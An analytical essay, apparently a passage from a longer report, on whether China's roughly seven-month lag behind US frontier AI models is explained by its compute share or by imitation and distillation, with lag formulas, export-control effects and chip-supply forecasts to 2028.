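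Individual labs' lags have changed more than the national average. DeepSeek-R1 was about two months behind the American trend line when it came out in January 2025. DeepSeek-V3.2 was seven months behind in December 2025, DeepSeek-V4-Pro was nine months behind in April 2026, and the August update was eight months behind. R1 was an unusually good result, so some decline was to be expected. But DeepSeek also had far less compute than the leading American labs, and its compute had probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's. The national lag stayed about the same because Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai produced the best Chinese models instead.

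## Whether compute or imitation explains the steady lag

Premise 4 of Ho's argument is that nothing explains the steady lag better than a steady compute ratio. The main rival explanation is imitation: Chinese labs copy American methods and train on the outputs of American models, which could keep them only a few months behind regardless of their share of the chips. Imitation probably shortens the lag. Whether it also keeps the lag steady depends on whether its benefit has been growing, and nobody has measured that.

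### The lag that training compute predicts

The largest training runs allow the most direct test, because one dataset gives growth rates for China and for everyone else. In Epoch AI's preferred fit, these runs grow 2.9x a year in China and 4.8x a year elsewhere. If methods improve 3x a year, the drift formula gives:

ln (4.8 / 2.9) / (ln 4.8 + ln 3) = 0.50 / 2.67 = 0.19 years per year

The lag should therefore lengthen by about 2.3 months a year. The table shows the same calculation for Epoch AI's two alternative fits, with each result projected over 1.6 years, the time between the midpoints of the first period of lag measurements (June to December 2024) and the last (January to August 2026).

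| Fit | Growth elsewhere | Growth in China | Change in lag per year | Change over 1.6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten largest models, preferred | 4.8x | 2.9x | +2.3 months | +3.7 months |
| Single largest model | 4.2x | 3.1x | +1.4 months | +2.3 months |
| Ten largest models, best score on the main test | 4.3x | 3.5x | +1.0 months | +1.6 months |
| Observed lag | – | – | – | −0.3 months |

The preferred fit misses by four months, more than the lag's margin of error of two to three months. The other two miss by 2.6 and 1.9 months, so they could still be right. The table assumes that the trends continued after January 2025, when Epoch AI's data end.

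The prediction is less accurate for earlier years. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from a Washington think tank, gives approximate values from an Epoch AI chart of the ECI. The best American model led the best Chinese one by about 26 points in September 2023 but by only three in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. The gap narrowed even though, on the preferred fit, the ratio of training compute nearly doubled over those 16 months. However, Chinese labs were probably recovering from a late start, and scores from 2023 are unreliable. By November 2025 the gap had widened again to about nine points.

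### What a tenfold ratio predicts

At the growth rates used earlier (5x a year for compute and 3x for methods), a tenfold compute ratio means a lag of 10 months if China gets new methods at once, and 13 months if it gets them six months late. The observed lag is only about seven months. Chinese labs could make up the difference by getting more capability out of each operation. If they are E times as efficient as American labs using methods of the same age, the formula becomes:

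lag = (ln R − ln E + a·s) / (g + a)

The table solves this for the value of E that gives a lag of seven months.

| Compute ratio | Source of the ratio | Predicted lag, methods shared at once / six months late | Efficiency advantage needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 | National stocks at the end of 2025, with smuggled and rented chips | 7 / 9 months | 1.0 / 1.7 |
| 10 | Ho's round number for labs | 10 / 13 months | 2.1 / 3.6 |
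| 22 | OpenAI and Z.ai, research spending in 2025 | 14 / 16 months | 4.5 / 7.9 |
| 87 | OpenAI and DeepSeek, chips at the end of 2025 | 20 / 22 months | 18 / 31 |

With a tenfold compute gap, explaining the lag requires only a modest advantage, between twofold and fourfold, and may require none. If methods improve 10x a year, Ho's best guess, and spread immediately, a tenfold gap alone produces a seven-month lag. The national compute gap also requires little or no advantage, but the gap between individual labs is hard to explain without a large one.

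### Inventing, copying and following

Chinese labs have gained some efficiency by inventing better methods. DeepSeek developed multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while answering, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) argues that the chip shortage pushes Chinese labs to look for alternatives to bigger models. She credits DeepSeek-R1 with making very large mixtures of experts popular among open models.

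In his Epoch AI essay, Ho accepts that labs with less compute have good researchers and more reason to take risks. He still expects American labs to invent faster, because they pay more and have more compute for testing ideas. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Google introduced the transformer, and OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models. DeepSeek also publishes its inventions, so American labs can use them, and inventions that both sides use don't change the compute ratio.

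Statistical evidence gives no sign that Chinese developers get more out of their compute than American ones. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It estimated how a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, depends on its training compute, release period and developer. Expressed as a multiple of compute, the developer's effect was 2.3 for DeepSeek, about seven for Alibaba's Qwen and 10 for OpenAI, relative to small developers. The errors in these estimates are large, especially for OpenAI, whose training compute had to be taken from outside guesses. In the same regression, shared progress in methods came to 7.5x between the first and last periods, or about 3.5x a year, close to the 3x assumed here.

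Copying is a more likely explanation for the steady lag than invention. The academics who built RoseTTAFold, a near-copy of AlphaFold 2, knew only the broad design of Google DeepMind's model, because the full description came out on the same day as their own paper. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3 percent on a measure of structural accuracy, against 90.2 percent for AlphaFold 2, and Ho estimates that it took about half the compute. Reasoning models spread even faster. Ho has heard that Anthropic reproduced the method within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after the announcement, using perhaps a tenth of the compute of OpenAI's o1.

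But even a lab that copied every method instantly would stay at least 10 months behind if it had a tenth of the leader's compute, except for a while after a big jump like the switch to reasoning models. Ho adds that knowledge also flows from Chinese labs to US labs.

A follower also gains an efficiency advantage if it skips some experiments and uses the freed compute for bigger final runs. The shares that Denain and Wu calculate would give MiniMax an advantage over OpenAI of a factor of about 2.4, and Z.ai one of about 1.3. MiniMax's figure would reconcile a tenfold compute gap with a seven-month lag if methods spread immediately, but it depends heavily on one video model. Z.ai's would shorten the lag by only about a month.

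### Distillation

Training on a stronger model's outputs can help more than copying methods, because the outputs contain some of what the American lab used its compute to learn. DeepSeek demonstrated this by having its own R1 model write about 800,000 worked examples, roughly 4 billion tokens, and training several smaller Qwen2.5 models on them. The table shows the smaller models' scores on competition mathematics (AIME and MATH) and expert-level science questions (GPQA).

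| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Ho calculates that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed by a factor of several on GPQA and of hundreds or more on MATH. He distrusts the difference because it suggests that the gain depends on the choice of benchmark. He has two weaker examples for broader abilities. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of how it was trained. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters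 than the models they were distilled from, and voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time. However, the mini models do much worse on some other tests, particularly ones that require a lot of knowledge.

From this, Ho tentatively guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it. He thinks invention and copying add little to this effect because they help both sides. His estimate is close to the two- to fourfold advantage that, under the formula, would turn a tenfold ratio into a seven-month lag.

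Some developers think distillation helps less. Drawing on experience at the AI company Zyphra, Beren (2026) argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point. Beren says the large gains come later, from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which a lab has to do with its own chips. Beren thinks labs distill mainly because it is much cheaper than paying human experts. On this view, distillation saves Chinese labs money and time on data but doesn't replace much compute.

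In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models through 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It argued that recent Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on such extraction. Anthropic competes with these labs and supports export controls, so it has an interest in that conclusion. But it was able to observe one case unusually closely. When it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

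Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to tell what distillation contributed to a particular model. In July the White House's science policy director, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot AI had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research found that K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of answers, but a model can also learn to do this from Claude's writing that people have posted online. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that other researchers saw no evidence of distillation and pointed to K3's technical innovations. Fable 5 came out only 37 days before K3, so it could have affected only the last stages of K3's training, although Moonshot had access to older Claude models for much longer. In September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses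 top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

China rejects the American claims, and American labs also train on the outputs of Chinese models. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) mentions a report that Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. But a lab gains most from a model better than its own, so distillation helps the lab that is behind more.

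### When imitation could hide a wider compute gap

If imitation always makes Chinese labs three times as efficient, it shortens the lag by a constant amount, about five months. The lag then stays steady only if the compute ratio does, so Ho's explanation still holds. But if the efficiency advantage grows, it can offset a growing compute ratio, and a steady lag would be weak evidence of a steady ratio.

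On Epoch AI's preferred fit, the ratio of US to Chinese training compute would have risen 2.3-fold over the 1.6 years between the lag measurements. If distillation gave Chinese labs nothing in 2024 and made them 2.3 times as efficient by spring 2026, it would have offset the entire increase. That gain is well within Ho's estimate of what distillation can do. A 2024 start is also plausible, since the FBI and other US agencies said in September 2026 that six Chinese companies had been mining American models since 2024, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026).

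Judging by Anthropic's two reports, the activity has grown enormously. The second report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), came out in September.

| Lab | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
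| Z.ai | – | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no count |

The September figures add up to about 190 million, more than 10 times the February total. Some of the increase may reflect better detection, and Anthropic gave no time periods for the February counts. OpenAI told Congress in February that Chinese developers had also changed their methods, moving from extracting a model's reasoning to combining synthetic data, large-scale cleaning and reinforcement-style training, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

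However, ten times as many exchanges would not necessarily bring close to ten times the benefit. If an exchange has about 10,000 tokens, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges contained more than 100 billion tokens, over 25 times what DeepSeek used to distill R1. Anthropic found in experiments that distillation can give a large boost with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. The labs may therefore have already gained most of the benefit by February.

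The timing doesn't fit the imitation explanation especially well either. The average lag rose slightly, from 5.2 months in 2025 to 6.7 in the first eight months of 2026, while distillation surged. The compute gap may have widened too fast for distillation to offset, or the additional distillation data may have helped little. Some of that data also came too late to affect the models in the 2026 average.

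Comparing Chinese labs gives mixed evidence on whether distillation explains the steady lag. Of the labs in Anthropic's February report, DeepSeek made the fewest exchanges, and its models went from two months behind the American trend to nine. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* had predicted that so few exchanges would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek-V4. DeepSeek's growing lag fits the idea that distillation keeps other Chinese labs close, but its compute probably also grew slowly. MiniMax made by far the most exchanges but produced none of the Chinese models that overtook an American leader.

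scaling01 suggests a better test. American labs put strong safeguards on hacking and biology, so other labs should find it harder to distill those skills. A Chinese model that relied on distillation should then be unusually weak in them. GLM-5.2's poor results in the British hacking tests fit this prediction, but they would also fit a model that Z.ai had tuned to public coding benchmarks.

This evidence suggests that the benefit of imitation has grown since 2024, though far less than the number of exchanges. Whether there was a widening compute gap for it to offset depends on whether national or lab compute matters. The national ratio, including smuggled and rented chips, was roughly stable or falling, so Ho's explanation needs no offset at that level. The ratio between leading labs probably rose. If it doubled, that should have added about three months to the lag, which a doubling in the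 benefit of imitation would cancel. For the labs, a rising compute ratio offset by more benefit from imitation explains the steady lag at least as well as a constant ratio does.

The compute gap could also have widened without changing the lag if overall progress sped up. For example, if the yearly improvement in methods rose from 3x to 10x, and both countries got the new methods at the same time, the compute ratio could have risen from 10 to 28 with the same lag. Progress on the ECI accelerated in 2024, but nobody knows how much of the acceleration came from methods.

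Cutting off distillation would show how much it matters. The earlier projection of a nine-month lag implies an efficiency advantage of only about a factor of 1.6. In Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, Kevin Xu, an investor who follows Chinese AI labs, expects a cutoff to set them back only temporarily. He expects independent labs to suffer most because the big technology companies have more data of their own.

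### Heim's view

Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher, argues that a country's total compute matters less for the quality of its best model than for how widely it can use AI. The earlier point that China can concentrate scarce chips on a few important models comes from his 2025 commentary for RAND. In his view, the American advantage is that ten times as much compute can run about ten times as many "AI workers" and support more leading labs.

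If Heim is right, a widening compute ratio should first affect the number of users and competing labs, and the lag could stay steady for years even if the ratio does not. Some evidence supports this. Moonshot AI had a model close to the frontier in July 2026 but had to stop accepting new users within days because it ran out of computing capacity.

Heim also predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones in 2025, but they didn't. The ability to concentrate chips evidently wasn't enough, probably because building a flagship model takes far more compute than the final training run alone. That supports Ho's emphasis on overall compute.

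The compute and imitation explanations are partly compatible. Heim told Time in January 2026 that he would expect a bigger gap without distillation (Ostrovsky, 2026, *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI*). He also expects export controls to have more effect as training runs grow. Matching a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs, and at some point China may struggle to assemble enough chips even for one project.

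### Comparing labs within one country

Comparing American labs with each other removes some of the differences between the two countries, because these labs work under the same export rules and can hire from the same pool of researchers. The most striking case is xAI (now SpaceXAI), whose Grok 4 took more than seven times as much training compute as GPT-5, by Epoch AI's estimates. At the growth rates used earlier, that should have put Grok 4 about nine months ahead, but its ECI score put it two to three months behind. If the speculative compute figures are right, OpenAI must have got roughly 14 times as much out of each operation.

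Overall compute predicts OpenAI's lead over xAI much better. OpenAI had 1.9 times as much compute as xAI at the end of 2024 and 2.8 times as much a year later. Those ratios correspond to a lead of three to five months, which is close to the actual lead. This supports Ho's choice to make his guess about overall compute rather than single runs.

Other American labs fit less well:

- Google DeepMind had more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025 and about 80 times what DeepSeek's founder described. Yet in July 2026 scaling01 found Google behind Chinese models on the Artificial Analysis index.
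- Anthropic had about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute but improved faster, by 18 ECI points a year compared with 14, even without counting Mythos Preview. Its compute was also growing faster.
- Meta's lab had almost as much compute as Anthropic but made none of the 15 American leaders that Chinese models later overtook. OpenAI, which had the most compute of the five labs at the end of 2025, made 11 of them.

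The location of the biggest data center is an even worse guide to capability. SpaceXAI owns the largest in the world, Colossus 2, but Epoch AI ranks models from Anthropic and OpenAI highest on the ECI, though Anthropic rents part of the site.

The connection between compute and capability is also loose among Chinese labs. ByteDance trained the largest known Chinese model and almost certainly has more chips than Moonshot or Z.ai, but those two startups have produced several of the best Chinese models of 2026.

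Mertens and colleagues, who compared many models, attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to training compute. They find that larger scale alone could account for the whole improvement from Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in their first period, to GPT-4.5, the best in their last. However, they estimate that GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10²⁷ operations to train, eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, so they may overstate the effect of scale. Their main conclusion holds without the guesses about closed models, but they exclude reasoning models, which brought the biggest recent gain in efficiency and helped DeepSeek come so close in January 2025.

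The same study finds that within companies, after adjusting for scale and date, models at the 90th percentile use compute 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th. A twofold or fourfold Chinese advantage would be small by comparison, and a country's best model at any moment may depend a lot on one lab's good luck.

### Why two steady series say little about cause

The usual way to test whether one thing affects another is to see whether they change together. If the compute ratio and the lag have both been constant, there are no changes to compare, and the data are consistent with compute having a strong effect, a weak one or none. The more closely premises 1 and 3 hold, the less evidence the US-China record provides about whether compute explains the lag.

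Both series are also short. The national ratio has only three year-end values, and for two of them nobody knows how many chips Chinese companies rented. The waiting times used to measure the lag come from only eight Chinese releases. With so few observations and so much error in each, the two series could easily resemble each other by chance.

Compute and imitation are hard to separate even for a single lab. Kratsios accused Moonshot of obtaining restricted Nvidia GB300 servers as well as distilling Fable, so either could explain K3's success. Large-scale distillation takes chips, but it also lets a lab use American companies' chips for work it would otherwise have to do on its own. Anthropic found, for example, that Moonshot had secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days, and that Alibaba had used Claude to help build its reinforcement learning environments.

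Greater capability can also lead to more compute. A lab with a better model attracts more customers and investors, so it can buy more chips. OpenAI has so much compute partly because of its leading models, so the correlation between compute and success among American labs overstates how much of that success compute caused.

Finally, a lag can be steady because copying takes a fixed time. Suppose a Chinese lab can only match what an American lab has already released, and needs four months to gather data and work out the method, then three months to train. It would always be about seven months behind. More American compute would move the frontier faster without changing the delay, as long as Chinese labs had enough chips to keep copying. The wide differences among Chinese labs are evidence against a single fixed delay, but are consistent with a typical delay of several months. A large, sudden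 change in Chinese compute would distinguish the two explanations, because the lag should change if it depends on compute but barely change if it depends on copying time.

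## What changes in chip supply have done and may do next

If compute determines the capability lag, a sudden change in China's chip supply should change the lag some months later. Three such changes have happened since 2025: the US ban on the H20, the licensing of the H200, and the US rule on chips in overseas data centers. The first two were probably too small to have a detectable effect, and the third took effect only in November 2026. Most forecasts show the compute ratio rising through 2028, and that rise would be a better test.

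### From chips to models

New chips probably take six to 12 months to affect a released model. Delivery and installation take perhaps two to six months, the main training run about three, and reinforcement learning, testing and release preparation perhaps one to three more. These are rough guesses, except for the three months, which Ho uses as an example. For Huawei's chips, counting from the start of manufacturing adds the five months that Epoch AI assumes it takes to turn a wafer into a finished chip.

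Losing rented chips can affect a lab faster than a sales ban, because the lab may have to interrupt a training run, while a ban leaves existing chips running. For example, DeepSeek released V3, which it trained on H800s, 14 months after legal sales of the H800 ended in October 2023.

Stockpiling lengthens the delay further. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the last months of 2024, just before US controls on it took effect. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026, so those controls may take about two years to reduce the number of chips Huawei can make.

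The next table gives estimates of how much each change should eventually move the lag. It starts from the 2.9 million H100e that China had at the end of 2025, including smuggled and rented chips, and uses the earlier growth rates of 5x a year for compute and 3x a year for methods.

| Change in supply | H100e gained or lost | Expected change in the lag |
|---|---|---|
| H20 sales lost after April 2025, at that spring's rate for three quarters | −180,000 | +1 week |
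| H200s sold to China in 2026 | at most about +100,000 | less than −1 week |
| All the H200s waiting in Hong Kong, if Beijing admitted them | +600,000 | −4 weeks |
| All overseas rentals, if Chinese companies lost them | −1.03 million | +2 months |

Even if compute matters as much as Ho thinks, none of these changes would clearly show up in the measured lag, because its margin of error is two to three months.

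### The H20 ban and DeepSeek's failed training run

The United States reversed the H20 ban after three months, but Beijing then discouraged purchases, so the lost sales were partly China's choice. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in the chip, and state-funded data centers had to stop using foreign AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

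If the delay is six to 12 months, the ban's effect should have begun to appear between late 2025 and spring 2026. The midpoint estimate of the lag rose from 5.2 months in 2025 to 6.7 in the first eight months of 2026, but that increase is within the margin of error and about six times what the lost chips can explain. The H20's main strength was serving users, so losing it probably hurt Chinese companies' capacity to serve users more than it hurt their best models.

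DeepSeek's attempt to train R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips shows that a chip shortage can delay a lab in ways the compute ratio doesn't measure. The ratio counts an Ascend at its rated speed, even if a lab spends months failing to complete a training run on it. Those months add directly to the lab's lag. DeepSeek's lag grew by five months during 2025, and the failed attempt may explain part of that, along with the slow growth of its compute. The national lag barely changed, because Alibaba released a strong model in July 2025.

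### Licensed H200s that mostly didn't arrive

The January 2026 rule let Nvidia ship China up to half as many H200s as it shipped to American customers for domestic use, and required each chip to pass through the United States for testing. By May the Commerce Department had approved about 10 Chinese buyers. But in July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

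The main obstacle was China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, which approves each purchase separately. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips that summer, which together made up about 5 percent of the more than 400,000 that they and Alibaba had approval to buy. Regulators wanted buyers to keep most of the rest in Hong Kong. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* calculates that 500,000 H200s need about 625 megawatts, more than the roughly 581 megawatts that all of Hong Kong's data centers have.

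Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. At $25,000 to $40,000 each, those sales amount to 60,000 to 96,000 chips. The 600,000 chips waiting in Hong Kong would be worth at least $15 billion at those prices, so Nvidia probably hasn't sold most of them.

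The H200s can't have affected the lag yet, since the first sizable deliveries came in the summer of 2026 and models trained on them would appear in 2027. Kimi K3 brought China to about five months behind in July without these chips, so the lag can shrink noticeably without a new legal supply. Moonshot pieced together capacity from several cloud companies to develop K3, according to Semafor's *Chinese tech grapples with compute shortage*. The company also credits better methods, saying that K3 converts compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows China AI's rise* in Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet. That gain, over the year between the two models, is slightly less than the 3x assumed here for the whole field, so it doesn't by itself explain why K3 gained ground.

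### The rule on overseas data centers

The November 2026 rule could remove far more compute than the H20 ban did. It requires a license when a data center outside the United States gives Chinese companies access to more than roughly 750 H100s' worth of computing power. It also covers chips used to train models that someone else then supplies to Chinese companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Existing providers have until February 17, 2027 to get a license.

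Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents the chips it trains on and prefers overseas providers. It normally releases a major model every six months, but internally expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. In that case, Kimi K4 might arrive around the middle of 2027. Moonshot has been looking for capacity in Europe, but the rule applies there too.

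China's lag grows daily until its next strong model comes out, so longer gaps between releases raise the average lag. The lag averages three months more than on release day if releases come every six months, and six months more if they come every 12. If China depended on Moonshot alone, and each new Kimi model came out as close to the frontier as the last, moving from six-month to 12-month gaps would therefore add three months to the average lag. Other labs' releases would reduce this effect.

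Reports of delays do not yet show the rule's effect, because American labs were making distillation harder at the same time. The Business Times' sources say Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5 partly because of the labs' safeguards against distillation, and they expect the rule to cause further delay. Moonshot has also had more trouble collecting data from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and has turned to Google's and Meta's.

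Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, interviewed for *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, expects anti-distillation measures to mainly slow intermediate releases, which depend on later training, and the loss of remote access to overseas computing to hurt the large training runs behind new flagship models. Paul Triolo, a consultant interviewed for the same article, says Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas Nvidia chips than other Chinese developers do. Z.ai and DeepSeek have worked with Huawei on training systems.

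These differences could help separate the effects of compute and distillation. If compute matters more, Moonshot and Alibaba should fall behind DeepSeek and Z.ai during 2027. If distillation matters more, all the labs that relied on it should lose ground, wherever their chips are. The comparison will be imperfect because Z.ai also expects the rule to hurt it, and Washington may grant some licenses.

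A strict rule could also affect labs that haven't said they rent chips. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study of the published weights of leading Chinese models. The study found numerical patterns suggesting that developers trained the models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nvidia can't legally sell those chips to China, so the developers would have had to rent or smuggle them.

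### Forecasts of the compute ratio

In his April 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho thought the compute gap was unlikely to narrow much over the next two to three years and might widen. American companies were building data centers with millions of chips each, while export controls and weak domestic production held China back. He thought smuggling chips and renting compute could offset some of China's disadvantage, and that China had a better chance of catching up later. The rule on overseas data centers has since made renting harder, which strengthens his case that the gap might widen.

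Epoch AI doesn't expect Huawei to make up the difference soon. It forecasts that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, or 6 percent at the extremes of its confidence intervals. If Huawei then had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. In that year, Huawei would make just under a million H100 equivalents and Nvidia nearly 100 million.

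That forecast depends on how fast China's main memory maker, CXMT, can expand production of HBM, the fast memory without which processors are of little use for large-scale training. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT raises production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 at the end of 2028, and that Huawei gets 65 to 75 percent of the output. Processors are probably less of a constraint. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, could make tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them.

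Huawei would remain far behind Nvidia even if the memory forecast were badly wrong. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as it could get from Chinese suppliers in 2028, which Epoch AI considers implausible, its output would still be 11 percent of Nvidia's. By 2030, a very optimistic expansion of Chinese memory production might allow 12 to 18 million H100e a year, but Nvidia would have made several times as many in 2028.

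Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS smuggling estimate, forecast that China would acquire compute equal to about 320,000 B300s, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, in 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 150,000 to 600,000. He expected about 60 percent of that compute to come from H200s, 25 percent from Ascends made in China, and the rest from smuggled chips and Ascends made abroad through proxies. The H200 share comes to about 480,000 chips if a B300 counts as 2.5 H100s, or 730,000 if it counts as 3.8.

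The number of H200s sold was at most about a fifth of that. Judging by the stockpile in Hong Kong, Grunewald was close on how many would be available, but Beijing didn't let most of them in. If Epoch AI is right, Huawei will produce about three to four times as much computing power as he expected, partly by using slower memory in half its chips. His total of 800,000 to 1.2 million H100e could still be about right, since Huawei's 880,000 and the H200s sold already add up to more than 900,000.

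*Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from the think tank Institute for Progress, modeled how different export policies would affect the compute that the US and China each acquired in 2026. It focused on the B30A, a proposed chip with half the B300's performance at about half the price. It assumed that American chip designers would supply 6.89 million B300-equivalents that year, that China would make 167,000, and that US customers would get 75 percent of the American chips not going to China. With exports banned and no smuggling, the US would acquire 5.17 million, 31 times China's total. If smugglers brought 4 percent of the American chips to China, China would have 443,000 and the ratio would fall to about 12.

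| Scenario for 2026 | US-to-China ratio if chipmakers can expand supply | Ratio if supply is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Exports banned, no smuggling | 31 | 31 |
| Exports banned, 4% of chips smuggled | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| China orders 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| China orders 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| All American chip companies sell heavily to China | 1.6 | 0.9 |

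The scenario with smuggling is closest to what happened, because the US government never approved Blackwell sales and few H200s arrived. The ratios cover only chips acquired during the year. Adding a year of chips at a ratio of 11.7 to the stocks at the end of 2025 would raise the national ratio, counting smuggled but not rented chips, from 7.4 to about nine, and add about a month to the lag. IFP favors strict controls, but its table is useful even to readers who oppose them, because it shows that US export policy could change the ratio more than any plausible growth in Huawei's output.

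By contrast, Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, assumes that China's share of world AI compute will rise from about 11 percent to 15 percent by 2031, based on forthcoming work by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It measures compute by electrical power, which makes China's share look larger because Chinese chips do less computing per watt. Measured in H100e, China's current share is only about 5 percent in the same data. If its chips stayed equally inefficient relative to others, 15 percent of the power in 2031 would provide about 6.5 percent of the computing capacity. The projected rise may also be compatible with Epoch AI's main forecast, which ends in 2028, because China's share could shrink until then and recover afterward.

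Anthropic's *2028* (2026) predicts the largest change in the lag. It argues that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it stopped chip smuggling, remote access and distillation, and that Chinese models might stay only a few months behind if it didn't. Anthropic is lobbying for these policies, so it has reason to stress both their benefits and the danger of going without them. The paper doesn't derive the 12-to-24-month range, but the lag formula can be used to check whether it is plausible.

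### One forecast converted into months

Epoch AI's forecast can be combined with the stocks at the end of 2025 to estimate the lag at the end of 2028:

1. Nvidia makes 23 million H100e in 2026 and about 100 million in 2028. Steady growth between those years gives 48 million in 2027, for a total of 171 million.
2. If US customers get 75 percent, as IFP assumes, the American stock grows from 13.6 million to about 142 million. This leaves out Google's and Amazon's own chips.
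3. Huawei makes 0.9 million in 2026, then 1 percent of Nvidia's output in each of the next two years, for a total of about 2.4 million.
4. China's total then depends on what happens to smuggled and rented chips.

The table gives the lag if American compute grows 5x a year, the rate used earlier for leading labs, or 2.2x a year, the growth rate of the American stock in this forecast. In each case, methods improve 3x a year and both countries get them at once.

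| Smuggled and rented chips | Chinese stock (H100e) | Compute ratio | Lag at 5x | Lag at 2.2x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025, for comparison | 2.9 million | 4.8 | 7 months | 10 months |
| End of 2028, both grow as fast as the American stock | 21 million | 6.7 | 8 months | 12 months |
| End of 2028, both stay at their 2025 level | 5.2 million | 27 | 15 months | 21 months |
| End of 2028, rented chips disappear and smuggled ones stay at their 2025 level | 4.2 million | 34 | 16 months | 22 months |

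On these assumptions the lag roughly doubles by the end of 2028, unless smuggling and renting grow about tenfold. The results in the last two rows fall within Anthropic's range of 12 to 24 months. They are probably somewhat too high, because the forecast leaves out China's smaller chipmakers, any further legal imports and chips made with slower memory after 2026. Distillation could also shorten the lag, as it may be doing now. The full effect wouldn't appear until 2029 because of the delay between chips and models.

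The forecast is a much stronger test of Ho's argument than anything in the record so far. An increase in the lag of seven months or more would be easy to detect. If the ratio rose to about 27 but the lag stayed at seven months, compute could hardly be the main cause of the lag.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The lag could also grow even if the compute ratio stays the same, if AI systems take over more of the work of inventing better methods. American labs have the advantage here because they have better models and more chips to run them on. In April 2026, Ho expected this to become important within a few years.

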